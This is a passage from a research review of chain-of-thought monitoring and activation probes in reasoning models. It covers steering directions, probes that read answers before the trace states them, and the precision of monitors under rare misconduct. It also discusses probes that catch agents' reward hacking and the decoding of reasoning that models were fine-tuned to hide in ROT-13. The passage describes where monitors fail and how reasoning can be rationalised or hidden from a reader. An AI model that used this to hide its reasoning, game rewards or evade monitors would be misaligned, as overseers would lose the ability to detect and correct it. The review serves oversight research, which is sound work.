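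In the control experiments, directions for deduction and for setting up the problem had much less effect than the backtracking direction, as did random noise. But the noise still had some effect, and the researchers observed informally that it made the model backtrack more while leaving the text coherent. The reasoning model may have learned to reconsider whenever its internal state looks wrong, whatever the cause. If so, extra backtracking is weak evidence about what any particular direction means.

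### Borrowing the schedule from a reasoning model

If the base model already contains useful directions, it may lack only the ability to use them at the right time. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a hybrid of two models. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with very few features to sort about 430,000 sentences from reasoning traces into a small number of categories. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model write sentences of that kind. They also trained one general vector on randomly chosen stretches of reasoning to capture what the traces have in common, such as the use of the first person.

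The base model then wrote the solution while a reasoning model processed the same text. At each token, the reasoning model's activations indicated which category should come next, and the researchers added the matching vector to the base model's activations. In the most successful pairing, they steered only about one token in eight. They measured success by how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the steered base model closed.

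In the latest version of the paper, the hybrid recovers about 76% of the gap when the reasoning model learned by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% when it learned by distillation (imitating a stronger model's traces). An earlier version gave more prominence to its best single result, 91%. The difference between training methods makes sense because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does occasionally, while imitation can teach it new behaviors. So "learn when" is a reasonable summary for reinforcement learning, but these results don't support it for distillation.

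Even for the first group, timing is only part of the explanation. The earlier version reports how the researchers' best hybrid performed on MATH500 after they removed parts of it. This hybrid paired Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning.

| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector plus random directions | 77.2% |
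| General vector plus trained directions, category chosen at random | 77.8% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% |

The general vector alone accounts for 13.4 of the 21 points gained, or nearly two thirds. It contains no information about which kind of step to take, so this part of the gain looks a lot like the effect of "To" in the previous experiments. Choosing the right category at the right moment adds 6.6 points over choosing at random (about 33 questions out of 500), which is a real contribution but a smaller one than the title suggests.

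The reasoning model influenced what the base model wrote, as well as when it was steered. At each steered token, the researchers tried several strengths and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. The row with random directions suggests that this selection does little by itself, assuming it was also used there. It could do more when the trained directions produce better candidates.

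### Causing reasoning without detecting it

A direction that starts reasoning can fail as a detector of reasoning, as feature 8629 shows. He and colleagues recorded the feature's highest activation over the first 20 tokens on 200 GSM8K questions. It averaged 0.10 with step-by-step prompting and 0.01 with direct prompting, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.13. Its correlation with the type of prompt was 0.14. They call this a strong association, but it accounts for only 2% of the variance, and the gap between the averages is about 0.3 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual convention.

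The average is so low and the spread so wide that the feature must have stayed at or near zero in most of the step-by-step responses. An overseer who used it to detect reasoning would therefore miss most of it. The low activation also counts against the team's broader conclusion that step-by-step prompts work by activating such features. Raising feature 8629 can make Llama write out its steps, but that doesn't seem to be how it usually happens. The feature also doesn't indicate whether the reasoning is good, since its correlation with correct answers was close to zero under both prompts.

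Ward's backtracking direction fails as a detector for a different reason. It is active through much of the trace, including long stretches with no backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. The researchers state this plainly, though they base it on case studies rather than a measured detection rate. They suspect the direction is one of several signals that the model adds together, which would also explain why only a fairly strong push along it has an effect.

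A feature can reliably start reasoning when raised and still be a poor way to detect it. If any one of ten features is enough to start reasoning, and each accounts for a tenth of the cases in ordinary use, then raising any one of them starts reasoning every time, but watching only one catches 10% of the cases. If the features instead have to add up to a threshold, each will also often be active when no reasoning starts, so watching one will produce false alarms as well as misses.

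Sparse features in general often seem to detect certain tokens without causing the model to produce them, or the reverse. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and gave each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens associated with it. The output score measures how much raising the feature's activation makes the model produce those associated tokens. Few features scored high on both. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones.

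Arad and colleagues describe a feature that activates on the word "primary". Strongly amplifying it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", instead of writing about primary things. Another feature has an input score of zero, yet moderately amplifying it produces fluent sentences about someone's hair. Dropping features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. These scores concern individual words, so they don't carry over directly to something as broad as reasoning, but the distinction between what activates a feature and how it affects the output explains how feature 8629 can fail to activate on reasoning-like text and still trigger a worked solution.

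*ChainSearch* (2026) uses a controlled arithmetic task in which a model may have to backtrack as it searches for a solution. A linear probe can tell from the activations whether the reasoning is correct, but steering along the probe's directions does not consistently improve the reasoning. Activations can encode that a sum is wrong without encoding the right answer, so steering them towards "correct" may only remove the error signal.

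*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) provides a sharper comparison, in a setting other than reasoning. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct conflicting instructions, such as to answer in JSON and in plain text, and tried to steer which one it followed. The direction expected to work best, based on how well it separated the cases, scored only 0.156 on their measure of genuine success and caused refusals and repetition. An average of directions from several probes scored 0.530.

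Monitoring therefore needs separate tests for detection and control. A good detector may be useless for making a model think more carefully, and suppressing a known trigger doesn't guarantee that the model has stopped reasoning, because other triggers may remain. Sometimes, though, one direction can serve both purposes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes directions that predict a model's final answer before it has written any reasoning, and steering along them makes the model change that answer.

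## Probes that read the answer before the trace states it

Once a model has settled on its answer, the rest of its reasoning trace may only look like deliberation. Researchers can check for this by estimating, at each point in the trace, what the model would answer and comparing that with what the text has revealed so far. Boppana and colleagues did this with two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They call a trace *performative* when the model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out.

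### Three ways to read an unfinished trace

They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mostly tests recall, while the science questions in GPQA-Diamond usually take several steps. They tried three ways of predicting the model's eventual answer at each point in a trace.

The first was an *attention probe*, which reads the activations of every token so far at one layer. In its simplest form, it learns a vector $q$ that decides how much weight each token gets, and then classifies the weighted average:

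$$z = \sum_t a_t h_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}}$$

The researchers trained the probe on MMLU traces cut off at random points so that it would work on traces of any length. The second method, *forced answering*, cut the trace off and made the same model choose an option immediately. In the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as a CoT monitor, reading the trace so far and reporting which option the model had settled on, or "N/A" if the text didn't show one.

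On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate almost from the start, while the monitor caught up much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved at similar rates. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. A difference of 0 means that the answer becomes readable from the activations and from the text at the same pace.

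| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is much cleaner in DeepSeek-R1. By this measure, gpt-oss-120b's traces are partly performative even on GPQA-Diamond.

Difficulty also depends on the model. In a distilled version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, probe accuracy on MMLU started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. A small model may need to reason through a question that the full model can answer from memory.

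The monitor was at a disadvantage on easy questions because the "N/A" option was meant to discourage it from solving them itself. A capable reader who solved an MMLU question could usually predict R1's answer without seeing any of the trace, since both would be right. So the gap shows that the answer is present in the activations before the trace states it, but it doesn't show that the answer could be predicted only from the activations.

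### Backtracking and stopping early

R1 backtracked less often in traces where the probe was confident of one answer throughout, though some of the backtracking in those traces might still be performative. The monitor marked each step in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe gave one answer at least 90% probability from beginning to end. Marked steps made up 2.0% of all steps in those traces, compared with 4.5% in the others.

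The abstract says these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, which is a stronger claim than a ratio of a little over two supports. The ratio may also reflect the difficulty of the questions, because a model is more likely both to be unsure and to backtrack on a hard question.

The link between backtracking and the probe's confidence is much weaker at the level of individual steps. On MMLU, R1 backtracked twice as often in the ten steps after a 20-point shift in the probe's confidence as in other stretches. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in gpt-oss-120b the backtracking tended to come before the shift. Changing the ten-step window or the 20-point threshold also changed the results substantially. A "wait" is therefore poor evidence that the model changed its mind at that moment, though it is some evidence that the model was unsure about the question.

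If a probe can read the answer early, a developer can save tokens by stopping the trace once the probe is confident enough. Stopping R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, so the figures evidently depend on the confidence threshold.

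### Where the answer settles

Cutting the trace can locate the change without a probe. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced three models to answer after every sentence of their traces. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence $i$, the *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest jump:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

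Defining the boundary as the largest jump guarantees that every trace has one. But in gpt-oss-20b the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which suggests a real transition. The jump came 43% to 68% of the way through that model's traces, depending on the benchmark, and 13% to 23% of the way through those of a Gemma 4 model. Its position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the questions. These figures exclude traces for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning.

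Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. To test this, they changed some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems by up to 5. With 20% of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and 95% when they came after it. With 50% changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

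This comparison isn't quite even. When the researchers altered the later text, the model still had the intact earlier text, but when they altered the earlier text, they removed everything after it. The later text also affects the answers, since heavily corrupting it changed more than a quarter of them.

More importantly for monitoring, the boundary may be the sentence where the model visibly finishes the calculation. The rest of the trace would then be redundant checking, and no reasoning would be hidden from a monitor.

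Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when nine models' activations indicated the correct answer with when their text stated it. After each step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer using the *logit lens*, which applies a model's output matrix to its intermediate activations, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The estimate and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they flagged, the estimate hardly changed during the step.

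These percentages probably depend as much on the logit lens as on the models. On MMLU-Pro, agreement was 90% for Qwen2.5-7B, 19% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 90% for the 32-billion one, and it's hard to see why the middle model alone would reason so differently. In a separate, more convincing test, replacing the text at steps where the estimate was stable changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

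On tasks that need a long chain of dependent steps, the answer forms late. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model decide whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Their probe's accuracy in predicting the answer stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then passed 90%. On easier tasks they found early signals, which they attribute to pattern-matching rather than a worked-out plan. These results agree with the difference between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, and with Korbak and colleagues' argument that long enough computations must pass through the text.

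### Answers readable before the trace begins

On easy tasks, a probe can read a model's answer from its activations before the model writes a word. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested five ordinary chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes/no question. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from the activations at that final colon.

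| Task | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688 to 0.878 |

The AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was lowest for logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally improved accuracy the most. One would expect this if the models work out those answers in the text.

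Steering along these directions often flipped the answer, more often than steering by the same amount along perpendicular directions. In one case, a model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. After steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. The researchers call this *confabulation*. They use *non-entailment* for cases where the model states true premises but draws a conclusion that doesn't follow.

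However, the steering applied to every token the model wrote, including the answer, so some of the flips may come from pushing the model towards "yes" or "no" at the end without changing any earlier belief. Steering also often damaged the reasoning. GPT-5-mini classified 200 randomly chosen traces with flipped answers, and 108 of them had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. Only 47 were clear confabulation and 40 were non-entailment.

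In gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model tested, the probes were considerably weaker than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect on all four tasks.

The evidence of causal influence in reasoning models is better when the decision is whether to use a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted this decision from activations just before the trace in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. At the strongest settings, steering changed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, benchmark and direction, while a vector taken from an unrelated true/false task never changed it.

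The traces often justified the new decision. When Qwen3-4B was asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, it normally explained that it couldn't. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

An early readout like this may still depend largely on the prompt. One of the two benchmarks combined a set of requests that matched the available tools with a set that didn't, so a classifier given only the prompt might also predict the decision well. The probe's predictions before the trace agreed with those at its end in over 80% of cases, so some traces may still have changed the decision.

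### Refusal at the first thinking token

Developers hope that a reasoning model will use its trace to consider whether a request is harmful. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this in four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using thousands of harmful and harmless requests. A linear probe on the first thinking token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.95 when they scored the harmful and harmless requests separately.

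A control classifier trained only on the word at that position did little better than guessing, so the signal doesn't come from the word itself. But this is a weak text-only baseline, because the probe could draw on the whole request. A classifier that read the whole request might predict refusals too. Until someone makes that comparison, the result shows that the model has the information early, but not that it has made a decision a reader of the prompt couldn't foresee.

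The behavioural tests are more informative about whether thinking affects the final response. Ri and colleagues cut each trace at several points and sampled eight final responses from each cut. They scored the disagreement among the responses as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction that were refusals. This score is 1 for an even split and 0.19 when 95% agree. The average disagreement was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the trace.

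Turning thinking on left a model's usual decision to comply or refuse unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Thinking changed the remaining decisions, but no model became both less likely to comply with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones.

They also looked for traces that swing between arguments for refusing and arguments for complying. For each swing, they sampled 100 responses from just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of responses already reached the same decision. Swings that had a significant effect nearly always moved the decision in the direction the text suggested. Real deliberation about safety seems to happen in these models, but not often.

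### Which steps matter

A probe might also identify the steps a model needs to reach the correct answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) counts a step in a mathematical trace as important if removing it stops the model from reliably reaching the correct answer. This is close to the kind of label needed for a test of process.

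They first used gradients to estimate how strongly each step influenced later ones, then deleted steps, starting with the least influential. They kept a deletion if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and still assigned the shortened trace a fairly high probability. The remaining steps typically made up about a quarter of the text needed to reach the answer. They labeled these steps important, and labeled the steps that the influence estimates had excluded at the outset removable.

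A small neural network trained on the activations of each step distinguished the two groups with at least 80% accuracy. It used only the step and the text before it, so the signal was present before the model wrote any later steps that built on that one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at most 60% accurate when reading the same text, compared with 50% for guessing.

This comparison favours the activation probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled steps, while Gemini was trained on none. The labels also came partly from the model's internals, though the researchers repeated the test with other labels to check for circularity. ModernBERT, a text model they trained on the task, did better than Gemini but still worse than the probe.

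Probes could also predict one model's important steps with high accuracy from a different model's activations as that model read the same trace. The second model had only the text, so the text contains the information. Activations are a convenient way to extract it, and they worked better than asking Gemini.

### The final answer or the next candidate

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, November 2026) raises an objection that applies to all the answer probes. Suppose a model is about to write "Maybe it's Bob". Its activation at that point must contain the information needed to produce the name Bob. If Bob turns out to be the final answer, a probe for the final answer will look successful, even if the model was only mentioning Bob as one possibility.

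To separate the two signals, they looked at moments when the next candidate and the final answer differed. They mainly used artificial puzzles with several candidates and asked the models to write out their reasoning in the visible response. For each correct response, they took the activation just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, if the right one hadn't appeared yet. They then trained two probes of the same form on these activations, one to predict the next candidate and the other to predict the final answer.

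| Model | Next candidate (guessing) | Final answer (guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The guessing rates differ because the next candidate is always a wrong one, which leaves one option fewer. The researchers therefore compared how far each probe exceeded its own guessing rate:

$$\Delta = (0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) \approx 0.70$$

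For Llama the difference was 0.58. In both models, the probe could easily read what the model was about to write but hardly read the conclusion.

A probe could read Qwen3.5-4B's final answer just before the model wrote it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe was 18% accurate, no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before the answer and 86% one token before. High accuracy at that last point is very weak evidence of when the model settled on its answer.

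To test whether the probe was too weak to find an answer that was there, the researchers added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, this signal raised the Qwen probe's accuracy to 32%, so the probe could detect a fairly weak signal of that kind. The model could still represent its answer in some other form.

In a causal test they describe as exploratory, they also replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer almost never changed. The candidate the model was about to mention was apparently quite separate from the conclusion it would reach.

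On MMLU, however, the order reversed, and the probe for the final answer did better than the one for the next option. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on, using an attention probe over the whole trace so far, as Boppana and colleagues had. When the next option and the final answer differed, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the next-option probe beat its own by 23. The advantage for the final answer was 40 points even before the trace had referred to any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe usually gave the model's answer and seldom the correct one, so it wasn't just solving the questions.

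The cause of the reversal is unclear because the task, the probe and the choice of positions all changed together. The researchers tried to test each model on both tasks under the same conditions, but the probes for the next candidate didn't train properly on the puzzles.

A likely explanation is that the models had not worked out the puzzle answers early. The Qwen3.5-4B probe did no better than chance at the end of the prompt, and neither did Llama when it had to answer directly. Many MMLU questions, however, can be answered from memory. This explanation would fit the contrast that Boppana and colleagues found, but it remains a guess until someone completes the comparison.

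### Which results survive the objection

The objection is strongest against readings taken in the middle of a trace or just before the answer. It applies especially to the logit lens used by Li and colleagues, because that method interprets activations as predictions of the next word. When Xu and colleagues saw the answer appear after the last digit, the model may have just worked it out, or may only have been about to write it. Some of the shifts in belief in R1's traces could also reflect the option R1 was about to discuss, which might be one reason they matched its backtracking so poorly.

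The readings taken before the trace are less affected, because at the colon after "Let's think step by step", or at the first thinking token, the model is usually about to write an opening sentence and not an answer. The MMLU result for Qwen3-8B directly supports the claim that reasoning models can have a readable answer early on easy questions. Experiments that cut or alter the trace are also largely unaffected, because they measure what the model does. However, forced answering measures what the model would say if interrupted, which may differ from what it would say after thinking further.

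Even if a probe finds a real early signal of the final answer, the model may not have decided on that answer yet. A teacher can often predict how a good student will answer an easy exam question before the student has read it and decided on an answer. To show that a model had committed to an answer, one would have to show that later reasoning couldn't change it.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probes predicted the models' answers to the anachronism questions almost perfectly before the reasoning stated them. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed only 2% to 14% of these answers, so the models hardly needed it. But substituting similar reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer changed 52% to 78% of them. The early answers were evidently provisional, since the text could still change them.

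### Reading a trace after an early answer

A trace is therefore a poor record of *when* a model reached its answer, at least on questions it finds easy. An overseer who reads several paragraphs weighing whether to comply with a request shouldn't assume the model was still undecided when it wrote them. A confident final check also shouldn't count as independent confirmation, since the model may have settled on its answer before writing the check.

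For many purposes, it doesn't matter when the model made its decision. A stated plan to misbehave is a good reason to block an action, however early the model formed the plan. Text written after a decision can still contain the reason for it, although the volume-control example shows that such a reason may be a rationalisation. On harder problems, changing the numbers before the commitment boundary often changed the answer, so at least that part of the trace influenced the answer.

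## What activation probes add to reading the trace

A probe adds little for an overseer who already reads the trace unless it reveals something the text leaves out, or finds what is there faster or with less compute.

### Uses for a reasoning detector

A probe that recognises reasoning could help an overseer find it outside its designated region, such as the working that Qwen3 writes in its answers when thinking is switched off. There seems to be no published test of an activation probe for this purpose. If the model writes its reasoning out, the overseer may not need a probe, because the judge model that Lei and colleagues used on visible responses almost always agreed with human annotators. Computation that the model doesn't write down is harder to detect, and a probe trained on reasoning text could easily miss it, as in the two-number example.

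A detector could also flag text whose tag and internal role disagree, such as a web page that scores as the model's own reasoning. Gupta and Tembey's test of role probes on inserted instructions comes closest, but it used Systemness, and nobody seems to have tested CoTness as an alarm. Their better AUROC, 0.77, is also low for this purpose. If the scores of harmless and harmful prompts are normally distributed with the same spread, that AUROC puts the two averages about 1.04 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts would catch only about 10% of harmful ones.

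The best-supported use of activation probes is choosing which passages to read closely. Nikankin and colleagues' probes were better at identifying the steps a mathematical solution depended on than Gemini was from reading the text. But nobody seems to have tested whether overseers catch more misconduct when they read only the selected passages. A probe that detects reasoning in general would also be little help in choosing passages, because nearly every passage in a trace is reasoning. An overseer needs a probe that detects a particular behaviour.

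### Rare cases and false alarms

Any such probe has to cope with the rarity of what it looks for. Suppose a million passages contain 1,000 true cases, and a probe detects 95% of them while raising a false alarm on 1% of the other passages. It finds 950 true cases and raises 9,990 false alarms, for a total of 10,940 alerts. The *precision*, meaning the share of alerts that are real, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{950}{10{,}940} \approx 8.7\%$$

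where $\pi$ is the proportion of true cases, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The same probe looks very different when true cases are more common.

| Proportion of true cases | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 99% |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095% for half of the alerts to be real. This problem is hard to see from an AUROC, because it summarises performance at every threshold, and the overseer can use only the strictest ones.

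It also matters whether the false-alarm rate is per passage or per trace, because a low rate per passage can still mean that most harmless traces are flagged. If a harmless trace has 200 passages and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring passages resemble each other.

Low precision is less of a problem if the probe only decides what a more careful monitor reads. The 10,940 alerts are about 1.1% of the passages, so the second monitor has 99% less to read, although the probe misses 50 cases. If the second monitor had the same two error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 903 true cases and 100 false alarms would remain, a precision of 90%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an agent that summarises a news story about cheating might well trigger both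 monitors.

Text monitors also raise many false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a test in which language models caught about 98% of the reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the intended task) in agents' logs. They also raised three false alarms for every two real catches, a precision of 40%.

### Nine tasks that are hard to solve by reading

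Ivanova and colleagues built nine tasks to help researchers develop methods that go beyond reading the trace. Most involve predicting what a model will do next, detecting the effect of an intervention, or identifying how a trace compares with others the model might have written.

They trained three kinds of activation probe, along with a logistic regression on word frequencies. The competition was GPT-5.2, which read the trace with either a task description alone or a few labelled examples as well, and gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 100. The researchers tested every method on data like its training or tuning data and on unfamiliar data. For the seven main tasks they used

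$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

Random guessing scores 0.25 on this measure, and a monitor that always answers yes scores 0.

Probes or word frequencies beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. On unfamiliar data, all four trained classifiers had slightly higher averages than any version of GPT-5.2, though those averages cover only the seven main tasks. No method was best on every task, and GPT-5.2 was competitive or better on several. Nearly every method was close to chance at recognising traces that would end in an answer the model seldom gives.

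Ivanova and colleagues deliberately favoured tasks on which GPT-5.2 falls short, since a task that a reader can already solve is little use for developing new methods. Their results show that such tasks exist, but not how common they are, because the chosen tasks are not a fair sample of what overseers look for.

The probes' clearest advantage was in predicting when Qwen3-32B would stop thinking. Given an unfinished trace, each method predicted whether the end-of-thinking tag would appear within the next 100 tokens. To label a trace, the researchers had the model continue it 50 times. They labeled it "yes" if the tag appeared 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 continuations, and "no" if at least 45 ran past 200 tokens. They balanced the two classes by prompt and by length, because long traces are more likely to be near their end.

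The task is harder than it sounds. In one example, Qwen checked its answer to a mathematics problem 13 times without changing it. Every test trace stopped just before the model stated an answer, so even the "no" cases looked nearly finished. All the probes had AUROCs above 0.90 on unfamiliar data, while GPT-5.2 did worse than guessing on the main measure.

That last result understates how well GPT-5.2 could distinguish the two classes. Its yes-or-no versions answered yes nearly every time, and a monitor that answers yes for 97% of both classes scores only 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.03, even if a different threshold would separate them better. The versions that gave scores had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.62 on familiar data, which is better than guessing but far below the probes.

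Another task used Gemma 3 27B's tendency to write increasingly self-critical text after repeated failure. The prompt gave the model a command it could use to "delete itself", and the user kept rejecting its answers. The methods had to predict whether Gemma would use the command in its next response, with labels based on 30 resampled responses. The trained classifiers again had a large advantage.

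Like the probes, the word-frequency classifier was trained on labelled examples, but its only input was words. On average, it ranked alongside the attention probes, so much of the probes' advantage over GPT-5.2 seems to come from task-specific training rather than from access to activations. A developer with enough labelled examples might get a good part of the benefit from a simple text classifier.

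### Forecasting a harmful response

Activations may add more when a developer wants to know early whether a response will be harmful. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict this from the activations on the prompt and the trace in seven open reasoning models. A small neural network processes the activations from each of several layers, and another combines their outputs.

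To get a forecast at every token, they kept the largest value so far of each coordinate in the network's intermediate vector $z$:

$$z_t^{\text{pooled}} = \max_{1 \le i \le t} z_i$$

The final score can fall even though the pooled coordinates can only rise, because the classifier may give some coordinates negative weights. Without pooling, the score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so any single reading was unreliable.

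For comparison with the probes, three language model judges read the traces and predicted whether the response would be harmful. For each model that wrote traces, the table gives the AUROCs of the best judge and of probes trained on that model's own responses, all on one test set.

| Model | Best judge | Probe on last token | Max-pooled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.852 | 0.833 | 0.971 |
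| Qwen3-4B | 0.863 | 0.887 | 0.968 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.833 | 0.871 | 0.957 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.848 | 0.934 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.750 | 0.837 | 0.963 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.791 | 0.712 | 0.934 |

The pooled probes outperformed the judges in every model, by 0.08 to 0.21. But the judges, like GPT-5.2 in the nine tasks, had not been trained on labelled responses. They also seem to have received only the trace, while the probes also had activations from the prompt. A text classifier trained on both the prompt and the trace would be a fairer comparison.

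Collecting a model's own responses takes a lot of resources, so the team also trained probes on existing texts placed in a template that asked the model whether they were harmful. They describe the results of the two methods as nearly equal. This holds for the Qwen3 models, where the pooled probe for the 14-billion-parameter version scored 0.959 with the template and 0.972 with the model's own responses. It holds less well for Gemma-4-31B, where the same kind of probe dropped from 0.934 to 0.817 with the template, although averaging the activations instead of taking their maximum raised the template score to 0.903.

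Overseers should care most about cases where the trace looks safe but the response is harmful. The team counted 3% to 12% of responses as such cases, depending on the model and dataset. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probes caught about 40% of them. The probes therefore add to reading the trace, since a reader would tend to miss these cases. But this detection rate is much less impressive than AUROCs of 0.95 suggest, and a 5% false-alarm rate is high for busy systems.

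The team then asked whether the trajectory of a probe's score over the trace contains more information than a single score for the whole trace. On average, the score fell at the start of the reasoning when the response turned out to be safe. They computed features of each trajectory, such as its average, trend, peaks and jump at the start of the trace, and trained a second classifier on them.

The trajectory features helped most where the original probe was weak. They improved every AUROC below 0.70, by an average of 0.217. For Gemma-4-12B, a probe trained on one safety dataset scored 0.307 on another, Aegis. This is worse than guessing, because the probe ranked the responses backwards, and reversing its output would have given 0.693. A trajectory classifier trained only on the first dataset scored 0.802 on Aegis, so it did more than reverse the ranking. Training the classifier on Aegis raised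 the score to 0.933, but a developer with labelled Aegis examples could also train a new probe on them.

In Qwen3-4B, the original probe already scored 0.875 on Aegis, and the trajectory classifier trained on the original dataset did slightly worse, at 0.863. On the unfaithful cases, it beat the single score in six of eight comparisons, but not significantly. Trajectories seem useful when a probe transfers badly, and less helpful otherwise.

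### A probe for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to misconduct by agents. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. Its researchers found a difference-in-means direction using simple synthetic code examples, then looked for ordinary web text that activated it strongly. One such passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use.

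This is good evidence that the direction isn't limited to the vocabulary of code. It also suggests a likely source of false alarms, because the passage only describes gaming a test. An agent that reads about reward hacking, or considers it and decides against it, might activate the same direction. Ruling this out would require test cases in which agents discuss cheating at length and then do the task honestly.

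Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss. It also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. That estimate depends on a broad definition, which seems to include copying a remembered solution when the model was told to solve the problem. But if the rate is close to that, false alarms are a minor concern during training, and a developer could use a moderately accurate probe to find faulty tasks or pause a run. The same probe would be much harder to use on deployed agents that seldom cheat.

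Probes can also retain a signal of misconduct when the text no longer shows it, as *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* found.

### Reading encoded and silent reasoning

All the probes so far measure something researchers chose in advance. If a trace were unreadable, or if the model reasoned without writing anything, an overseer would also want to recover the content of the reasoning.

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tested this with a simple cipher. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on about 85,500 responses. They had converted the traces in these responses to ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and left the answers in English. They then gave the model 50 two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state where the first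 American woman in space was born. In its encoded trace, the model correctly identified the person 73.5% of the time and the state 83.7%.

To decode the traces, they applied the logit lens to the model's intermediate activations.

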